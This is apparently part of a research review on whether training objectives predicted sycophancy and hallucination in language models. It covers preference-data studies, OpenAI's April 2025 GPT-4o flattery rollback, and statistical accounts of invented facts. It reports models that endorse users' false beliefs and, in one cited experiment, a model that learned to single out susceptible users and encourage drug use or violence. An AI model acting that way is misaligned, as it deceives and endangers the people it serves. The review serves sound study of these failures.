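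These results are compatible. When three speakers in a text have insisted on answer A, the next speaker is likely to say A too, so a model trained to predict text will tend to repeat it. Post-training can weaken that tendency. Post-training strengthened a different behavior, giving way to a user who merely sounds doubtful. But the base models already did this about half the time, so considerable sycophancy was present before post-training.

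Sun and colleagues also measured the effect of each stage of post-training separately. The smaller Gemma 2 base model changed its correct answers 2% of the time when questioned. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised that rate to 63%, and preference training then lowered it to 56%. In the larger model the rate barely changed, but a measure of how readily the model validated users' feelings rose from 0.04 to 0.29 with fine-tuning, then to only 0.32 with preference training. They saw the same pattern in Tulu 3, another family of models.

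Supervised fine-tuning alone can therefore produce a good deal of sycophancy. Human approval may still have contributed. People may have written or selected the example conversations because they liked them, or the examples may have come from an assistant already trained with RLHF. But the result counts against the simple account that sycophancy appears only when a model starts training against a reward model.

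### What the human comparisons rewarded

The 2021 forecasts were based on the assumption that evaluators approve of the wrong things. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the chance that people preferred an answer, with the other features held equal.

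Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test which of the two wins when they conflict. The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections explained nothing, while the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, although for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher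 45% of the time. Human judges also tended to prefer the truthful answers, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, but some of them may have believed them too, and they could not look anything up.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N grew, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer or repeat the user's mistake about a poet. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating mistakes about poets and giving biased feedback became more common. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues inferred that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. They also inferred that the reward model did not strongly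 penalize sycophancy, because training would otherwise have removed it.

All this was public eighteen months before OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o. Three years after the paper appeared, Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the Anthropic data and two other sets of comparisons. For each set, they took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of judgments from people in five countries. In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

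Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. On moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. The claim that people like agreement is therefore too broad to support a forecast. A forecaster would need to know who the evaluators are, what they read and what instructions they receive.

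Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether changing the reward changed behavior. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasized it and another with a judge that favored its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group endorsed users inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second group 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training. This is direct evidence that reward can cause sycophancy, but the effect is small given that the researchers picked the values to make it visible. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised sycophancy by about seven points without any training.

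### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when optimizing a reward should increase sycophancy and when it should reduce it. They start from the usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let s be the strength of optimization, the inverse of the penalty's weight β, so that a lighter penalty means a larger s. If training reached the exact optimum, it would reweight the starting model's answers as follows:

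new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(s × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. An answer with a higher reward becomes more likely and the others become less likely, but an answer that the starting model never gives still has a probability of zero.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. Every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 and every correction earns 0.5. At strength 1, the calculation is:

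agreement: 0.4 × e^1 ≈ 1.087

correction: 0.6 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.989

new share of agreement: 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.989) ≈ 52%

Swapping the two rewards, so that agreement gets 0.659 and correction gets 1.631, lowers agreement to about 29%. With the same starting model and algorithm, sycophancy increases or decreases depending on which kind of answer gets the higher reward.

Real answers of the same kind do not all earn the same reward. The general rule uses a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

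change in agreement = covariance(agreement, e^(s × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. When each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, the covariance equals the share that agree, times the share that correct, times the difference between the two groups' average weights e^(s × reward). In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.718 − 1.649). Dividing by the average weight over all answers, 2.077, gives about 0.12, the rise from 40% to 52%.

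Because the two shares are multiplied, the starting model matters as much as the reward. If it agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise agreement to 1.6%. RLHF can turn a moderate tendency to agree into a strong one, but at ordinary strengths it does little to increase a very weak one. The dispute about base models therefore matters for any forecast.

The condition is simpler when optimization is weak (small s). Then e^(s × reward) is close to 1 + s × reward, so sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. It is easy to measure but can be misleading when optimization is strong. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 4, while all corrections earn 0.5, the average favors correction, 0.5 to 0.4, and weak optimization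 makes the model slightly less sycophantic. At s = 1, however, the rare answers that earn 4 are weighted so heavily that agreement increases.

The gap comes from human judgments. Under the standard formula for converting reward differences into preferences, a gap of 0.5 means people choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. Across many pairs of answers, the gap depends on the average log-odds that people prefer agreement, not on the number of pairs in which they prefer it. The reward can therefore favor correction even when people slightly prefer agreement in most pairs, if they overwhelmingly reject it in a few.

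Shapira and colleagues guess that such a bias may arise because people find agreement supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, asking the same person to write the question and judge the answers should produce more sycophancy than using separate judges. That result would support the suggestion Kenton and colleagues made in 2021, but so far this is only a conjecture.

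### A prediction about which way each prompt will move

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, where the theory implies that gentle optimization should make a model less sycophantic.

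They tested this by splitting the prompts into two groups by the sign of the gap. They then used best-of-N sampling with answers from a different model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. As N increased, sycophancy rose in the group where the reward was higher for agreement and fell in the group where it was higher for correction.

Sycophancy in models was well known by 2026, so predicting that it occurs doesn't support the theory. The support comes from predicting whether sycophancy would rise or fall on each group of prompts, which the researchers worked out from reward scores before looking at the effects of optimization. Nobody had used those changes to build the theory, so they were use-novel. They could also have contradicted it, because the theory required a decrease on most prompts, whereas a general preference for agreement would suggest an increase everywhere.

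This was a weaker test than it may sound, because best-of-N sampling selects answers by the same scores that define the groups. If agreeing answers score higher, picking the highest scorer will tend to pick agreement almost by definition. The experiment did show that a score gap measured on answers one model wrote on request carried over to another model's ordinary answers. It did not show that human bias produced the gap, and it involved no training.

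The comparison for training itself is cruder. Across the full set of prompts, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its fine-tuned predecessor. That can happen even if the reward favors correction on most prompts, since large increases in sycophancy on a minority of prompts can outweigh small decreases on the rest. A stricter test would be to predict the change for each group of prompts, train a model against the reward, and then measure the change in both groups.

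The theory also implies a remedy, which is to penalize agreement in the reward. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing answer would keep agreement at 40%. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a similar penalty and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Agreement is hard to detect reliably in practice, because users often imply their views and a model can endorse them without saying so.

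### The five questions for sycophancy

1. When did someone first publish the explanation? OpenAI stated the general version for robots in June 2017. Kenton and colleagues applied it to language models in March 2021, and Cotra did so in September 2021 under the name sycophancy.
2. When did someone first report the behavior? Perez and colleagues reported agreement with users' opinions in language models in December 2022. A robot that misled its evaluators was public knowledge from June 2017.
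3. How specific was the forecast? The 2021 forecasts described deception, flattery and hidden failures as possibilities, without rates or comparisons, and neither singled out agreement with a user's opinions. The 2026 theory predicts the direction of change on particular prompts.
4. Did the training objective carry the inference? It carried the general worry, which follows from fallible evaluators without the robot. Getting from there to agreement with users also takes facts about what evaluators like and how the model behaves before RLHF.
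5. What result would have counted against the explanation? Almost nothing could have refuted the 2021 forecasts, since they allowed for honest models too. Evidence that evaluators do not favor agreement would have hurt the later explanation, and one of the three preference datasets comes close to providing it. A fall in sycophancy where the reward favored agreement would have counted against the 2026 theory.

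## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a known cause that did not give warning

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it was absurdly flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, the chatbot said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

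Researchers had attributed sycophancy to human approval since 2021 and had shown in 2023 that preference data can reward agreement. OpenAI also knew about the behavior, since its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Yet nobody seems to have used the explanation to predict that this update would be sycophantic.

### An extra reward for approval

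OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how the company builds such updates. Its engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, for instance on correctness, safety and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behavior.

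The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users rate a single answer with these buttons, whereas the usual preference data compares two. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict these ratings.

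OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an added signal could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting a mistaken user 0.5 points above agreeing, while the approval signal scores agreeing 1 point above correcting. If approval gets a share w of the total weight, agreement leads by:

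w × 1 − (1 − w) × 0.5

Correction stays ahead of agreement as long as w is below one third. In the simple RLHF model described earlier, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(s × lead), where s is the strength of optimization. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and s is 5, agreement falls to about 4% when w = 0.1 and rises to about 47% when w = 0.5. Users like agreement equally well in both cases, so we can't predict from their preference alone whether training will make the model agree more or less often.

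### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The version was known internally as HH.

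The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward signal also used. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether it does so by being useful or by flattering people.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. In both accounts, the company launched the update despite its own experts' misgivings because the user data looked good.

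The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### A direction is not yet a forecast

The preference-data explanation gave OpenAI reason to expect that rewarding approval might increase flattery, but not by how much. To decide whether to launch the update, the company needed an operational forecast, meaning an estimate of how much a particular change will move a particular measure, made early enough to act on. An example would be a prediction that, at the planned weight on thumbs-up data, the model would endorse users' mistakes twice as often on a fixed set of questions.

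Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closest to a forecast, five months before the update. They noted that developers were increasingly interested in training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and they tried this on a small Llama model, with another language model playing the users and giving the feedback. In conversations about politics, the trained model came to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with the rest.

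The researchers named the practice and the danger, and were surprised that the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. But they had set up the simulated users to reward bad answers. The results therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users. They do not show how often real people give such feedback, or how much harm it would do in a product with many other reward signals.

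It was also less certain than it looks now whether preference training would raise or lower sycophancy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N sampling with the reward model Starling-RM, and the chosen answers became less sycophantic as N grew. They suggested that this was because Starling-RM had learned only from synthetic preferences, with no direct human bias. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that preference training lowered one measure of sycophancy in two open model families and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in a third.

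There was, however, a reason to expect worse sycophancy from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They always come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, voiced the same suspicion before they did, but it does not appear to have been a forecast, since Lambert quotes it as a recent comment in an article published after the rollback.

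Testing each change separately may have failed to reveal the problem. In the example above, giving approval a quarter of the weight leaves correction ahead by 0.125 points. Suppose another change halves the primary signal's preference for correction, which on its own leaves correction ahead by 0.25 points. Together, the two changes put agreement ahead by about 0.06 points. OpenAI says that each of its changes had looked beneficial, but that in combination they may have tipped the balance toward sycophancy. It has not published the weights or scores needed to check this.

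The simplest reason the update got through is that OpenAI's launch process included no sycophancy evaluation, although the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests that OpenAI could have used, but they might not have caught the problem. The models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users rewarded bad answers. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had such tests, but he also questions what they would have shown.

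Still, even a crude test might well have caught the April model's flattery, which was so obvious that users complained right away. OpenAI would then have observed the flattery in the finished model rather than predicted it from the reward. The explanation was useful in practice because OpenAI could have used it to choose which test to run once it decided to reward approval.

### Was the thumbs signal to blame?

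The incident is consistent with the theory, since OpenAI added a reward for approval and the model became more flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that teams examined the update's components and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

But OpenAI identified this cause only after seeing the behavior. It calls its findings an "early assessment" and says that several changes may have contributed. It could have isolated the effect of the thumbs signal by training the same model again without it and comparing the two. It has published no such comparison, though its teams may have made one internally. The rollback doesn't show which change was responsible, because it reversed all of them at once.

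The system prompt is another plausible cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Changing the prompt reduced the harm before the rollback began, but this doesn't show where the flattery came from, because a new instruction can suppress behavior learned in training.

Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models a profile of the user, sycophancy rose by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini), while a profile of somebody else made little difference. Remembered details can therefore increase sycophancy without any change in the reward. However, the profiles were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long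 conversation separated the profile from the question.

The timing also casts doubt on the thumbs explanation. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it cannot explain the flattery in March. OpenAI's statements leave it unclear when the signal was first used. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier in the week of the post-mortem, describes learning from thumbs as part of how the company normally shapes its models, but the post-mortem says that the April update introduced the signal. Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting thumbs for a couple of years. OpenAI's two statements could both be true if earlier models had used the feedback in some other way.

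The closest public test of the attribution comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this signal, and tested each with real users on at least a million prompts.

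| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The versions trained to earn hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes repeated goodbyes for no reason. Han and colleagues attribute this to their data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Helpfulness scores also fell, by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, although the weight on helpfulness had not changed. This fits OpenAI's claim that adding a signal can weaken existing ones.

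The experiment shows that rewarding users' reactions can change a model's tone in a live product. It doesn't settle what happened to GPT-4o, because it used heart reactions rather than thumbs ratings and the team did not measure whether the model endorsed users' mistakes. The reward model did predict users' reactions well. Before using it for training, the team scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot with it, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that live tests had found. So a developer can forecast approval quite precisely without knowing which model behavior will produce it.

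The thumbs signal probably contributed to the April flattery, since the mechanism is clear and some controlled evidence supports it. The incident adds little support for the general theory, because memory, the system message or a trend already under way in March could have produced the same result. Shapira and colleagues likewise describe such company accounts as consistent with the preference explanation, and they call the evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy mostly observational.

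### What OpenAI did afterward

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users try certain models before launch. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's report, in which the main version of GPT-5 scores 0.052 for sycophancy and the latest GPT-4o scores 0.145 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October, adds tests for emotional reliance. The drop in sycophancy suggests that developers can reduce the behavior once they measure it, but GPT-5 differs from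 GPT-4o in too many ways to show which part of the April update caused the problem.

The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The five questions for the GPT-4o update

1. When did someone first publish the explanation? The general explanation dates from 2021, and Williams and colleagues applied it to users' thumbs in November 2024. OpenAI applied it to this update only after the rollback had begun, so that attribution is post hoc.
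2. When did someone first report the behavior? Reports of sycophancy in language models go back to December 2022. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with this version before launch, and users complained as soon as it was out.
3. How specific was the forecast? Earlier work warned that training on user feedback could produce flattery and manipulation. No published forecast covered this update or estimated the size of the effect.
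4. Did the training objective carry the inference? It carried the general warning, because a reward for approval favors whatever wins approval. A forecast for this update also needed the weights on the signals, the habits of people who click thumbs, and the strength of the existing check on sycophancy.
5. What result would have counted against the explanation? If OpenAI had retrained the model without the thumbs signal and found it just as sycophantic, that would have cleared the signal of blame. The company has published no such result.

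## Hallucination explained by next-word prediction

Researchers had seen text generators hallucinate for years before anyone published a detailed account of why training should lead to false statements.

### First reports and early warnings

In May 2015 Andrej Karpathy posted samples from a small network he had trained to predict Wikipedia one character at a time. One included a web address that did not exist, which he said the model had hallucinated. By 2018 researchers were describing image captions that mentioned objects missing from the picture, and translations that had little to do with the original sentence. Joshua Maynez and colleagues studied the problem in summarization in 2020, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites their work as an example of models adding facts that the source document does not contain.

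Two papers from later in 2015 criticized how developers trained such models. In June, Samy Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a model learns to predict the next word of real text, but has to continue its own text when it generates. An early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike the text it learned from, which makes it likely to make more mistakes. Researchers call this problem exposure bias, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the causes others have proposed for hallucination.

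In November Ferenc Huszár argued that maximum likelihood, the objective behind next-word prediction, is the wrong choice when the goal is natural-looking output. Maximum likelihood penalizes a model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gives a real sentence. The penalty is about 13.8 when p is one in a million, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Moving a tenth of each real sentence's probability to nonsense raises the penalty by only about 0.1. Training therefore favors spreading probability widely where examples are sparse, and a model that does so will sometimes generate sentences no person would have written.

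Both papers came after Karpathy's remark, although only by weeks or months. More importantly, neither predicted confident falsehoods about the world. Bengio and colleagues were concerned with mistakes that build on each other, and Huszár with output that looks unnatural. A model can make up a birthday without having made an earlier mistake, and the output looks natural.

### Imitating someone who knows more

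In 2021 an AI safety researcher gave an explanation that applies directly to invented facts. It covers any model trained to imitate people, including a language model trained on their writing. Suppose a biographer always looks up a person's birthday before writing it down. The finished text contains the date but not the search. A model trained on many such texts learns to state a date without hesitation, even when it has no information about it.

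A formula makes this more exact. Let h stand for whatever the author knew and the model does not. The model's probability for a text is then:

P(text) = sum over every possible h of P(text | h) × P(h)

Generating text from this distribution is equivalent to picking an h at random, according to the probability the model assigns to each, and then writing as if that h were known to be true. If the model has no information about a birthday, it in effect picks one of 365 dates at random and states it as fact.

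The same reasoning applies to differences in ability. If people doing a task can use a calculator for a small penalty, a model that is worse at arithmetic will copy them and use it too rarely. If the model knows more than the people it imitates, it will ask for information it doesn't need. Developers could put everything the author knew into the prompt, but if they leave something out, the model will make up the missing information without any warning.

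This explanation was post hoc, since the researcher cited hallucinations in GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a well-known problem. But the researcher also predicted that the problem would persist even in superhuman models trained by imitation. (The researcher expected reinforcement learning to help, a claim that belongs with the grading explanation.) The prediction is objective-based because the argument still leads from imitation to invented facts without the GPT-2 and GPT-3 examples.

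It is harder to say whether the forecast came true. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hallucination rates had fallen substantially since the early models but that the best models still hallucinated. This fits the forecast, but the forecast was about models trained by imitation alone, and these models had also gone through a great deal of post-training.

### Kalai and Vempala's statistical account

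Kalai and Vempala, too, were explaining something they had already seen when they published their account in November 2023. They mention invented article titles and lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting made-up court cases. One version of their abstract opens with language models' "mysterious tendency" to generate plausible falsehoods, for which they offer a statistical reason.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" calls facts that follow learnable rules systematic and facts that follow no pattern arbitrary. Its example of an arbitrary fact is that someone called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. A program that uses the same predictions to write whole sentences about people's lunches will write mostly false ones, because far more combinations of person, food, place and day are false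 than true.

Their proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that the model produces with the same probability and compare that probability with how often, on average, those statements occur in real text. If the two match in every group, the model is calibrated. They show that a calibrated model must produce false statements about arbitrary facts at some minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

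### Judging a text and writing one

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues gave a more general argument for this conclusion by comparing writing a text with the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid. They divided all the plausible texts of a given kind into valid texts, V, and errors, E. In the is-it-valid problem, a classifier has to tell the two apart. Half of its examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

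Any language model can act as this classifier. It counts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. For any model, as long as the training distribution contains only valid texts:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of is-it-valid examples that the classifier gets wrong.
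- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between two totals for the texts above the 1/|E| threshold: the probability that the model gives them and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

Suppose the classifier is wrong 15% of the time and δ is 0.02. For a birthday written in a fixed format, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so:

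err ≥ 2 × 0.15 − 1/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.28

At least 28% of what the model writes about birthdays will be wrong. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid response, the ratio of valid to wrong responses becomes 2/364 and the minimum drops to about 27%.

The bound holds because each kind of classifier mistake has a counterpart in the model's output. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error has a probability of only 1/(2|E|) in the is-it-valid examples, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

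The classifier may also reject valid texts. If all its mistakes are of this kind, and the valid texts below the threshold make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the is-it-valid examples. With δ at 0.02, the model must place at least 28% of its own probability on texts below the threshold. The valid texts among them get at most 1/|E| each, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, or 1/364. The rest goes to errors.

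### What the training objective contributes

In this argument, the training objective is the reason δ is small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 75% of the training distribution, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Scaling up the probabilities of those texts and scaling down the rest would then lower the training penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the penalty changes as this rescaling begins. If training has reached a point where no such rescaling helps, δ is zero.

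In Kalai and Vempala's account, hallucinations come from fitting a model to the distribution of text. Learning to predict the next token is statistically the same task as learning the distribution of whole documents, because the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Kalai and Vempala therefore don't treat token-by-token generation as the statistical cause, though they allow that it may matter for a network with limited computing power. This makes "next-word prediction" a convenient but slightly misleading name for the explanation.

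The account also doesn't imply that every system must hallucinate. A program that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does one that only repeats its error-free training documents. Both are poor models of text in general. Kalai and colleagues suggest the more useful example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says it doesn't know. They apply the bound only to base models and attribute the errors that remain after post-training to how benchmarks grade guesses.

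This is compatible with the 2021 argument that imitation gives a model no incentive to be calibrated, because the two accounts use "calibrated" to mean different things. A base model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance is well calibrated as a predictor of text. But each sentence it generates names one date without hedging, because people who know the date write that way, and the reader doesn't see the probabilities that would show the model's uncertainty.

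### Facts seen once

To get a number from the bound, a forecaster needs to know how often the model will have to write about facts it has never seen. Training data cannot show this directly, but there is a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine drawing N statements at random, where a particular fact has probability p on each draw. Two quantities turn out to be almost equal:

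expected share of the sample that is this fact, appearing exactly once: p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

chance that the fact is missing from the sample and comes up on the next draw: p × (1 − p)^N

The two quantities differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to one for a rare fact, and a very common fact adds almost nothing to either. Their sums over all facts are therefore close, so the share of the sample made up of facts seen once estimates the chance that the next statement will be about a fact not in the sample. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of further statements will concern people whose birthday is not in the sample.

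Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with the is-it-valid bound. Let s be the share of the N training examples that give a birthday found nowhere else in the data. With at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for chance variation in the sample. With s at 0.2 and a billion examples, the term is about 0.005, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 19% minus δ. With a million examples, the term is about 0.12, and the minimum falls to about 8% minus δ.

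Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating the birthday of a person missing from the data as if it were picked at random after training, which they can do because that birthday has no influence on training. No classifier can then do better than chance on that person. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about s. It memorizes every birthday in the data, including those seen once, and picks a random date for everyone else.

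So the birthdays seen once need not be the ones a model gets wrong. They show how many others are missing.

### A prediction about which facts

The theory came too late to predict hallucination in general, but it makes a newer and narrower prediction about which facts base models get wrong. They should hallucinate most about arbitrary facts of kinds that often appear only once in the training data, such as dates in obituaries or remarks in town meeting notes, and much less about national capitals, which appear repeatedly.

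Invented references don't fit this pattern. People who publish a paper usually want it noticed, so its title tends to turn up on websites, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate references, even though these were among the best-known hallucinations and the first example in their paper. They suggested limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model's parameters have to store much more than titles. The bound is only a minimum, so a high rate of invented references does not contradict it, but the theory does not explain this case, which was one of those that prompted it.

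*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops the capacity explanation by treating the model as a memory with limited space for telling facts from non-facts. In one experiment, a network with 15,145 parameters, one for each fact, gave most non-facts low scores but scored some as confidently as facts. This explanation can apply to facts that a model has seen many times.

### Tests on trained models

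Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They started with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then used it to generate 10,000 new records. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

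Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. The share of biographies seen once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained with a lower share hallucinated less. The exact relationship varied widely with model type and size, so they claim only that the direction holds.

These results were use-novel, because the theory predated the first of them by more than a year and was not built from them. But they were not very surprising, since anyone who thinks that models learn by repetition would expect more mistakes about rarely repeated facts, even without the bound. The results are highly probable under the theory and under its rivals, so they barely help us choose between them.

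The theory's miscalibration term led to a prediction that few people would have made without the theory. If good calibration forces a model to hallucinate, then making its calibration worse could reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this on a T5 model by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. Miscalibration rose, hallucination fell by roughly 40%, and the model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

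But in the GPT-2 models, repetition near the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. The theory does not explain why the timing should matter. The models were also small by current standards, and Miao and Kearns fine-tuned them on artificial biographies instead of pretraining them on ordinary text. The published paper lists the two researchers who proposed the theory as its reviewers, so confirmation from a more independent group would be welcome.

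Data from current chatbots are less favorable to the theory, though they test it only loosely. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching medical terms to codes from a standard list. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models hallucinated its code was only −0.04. However, the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may not resemble the models' training data. The theory also concerns the share of facts seen once, not frequency in general.

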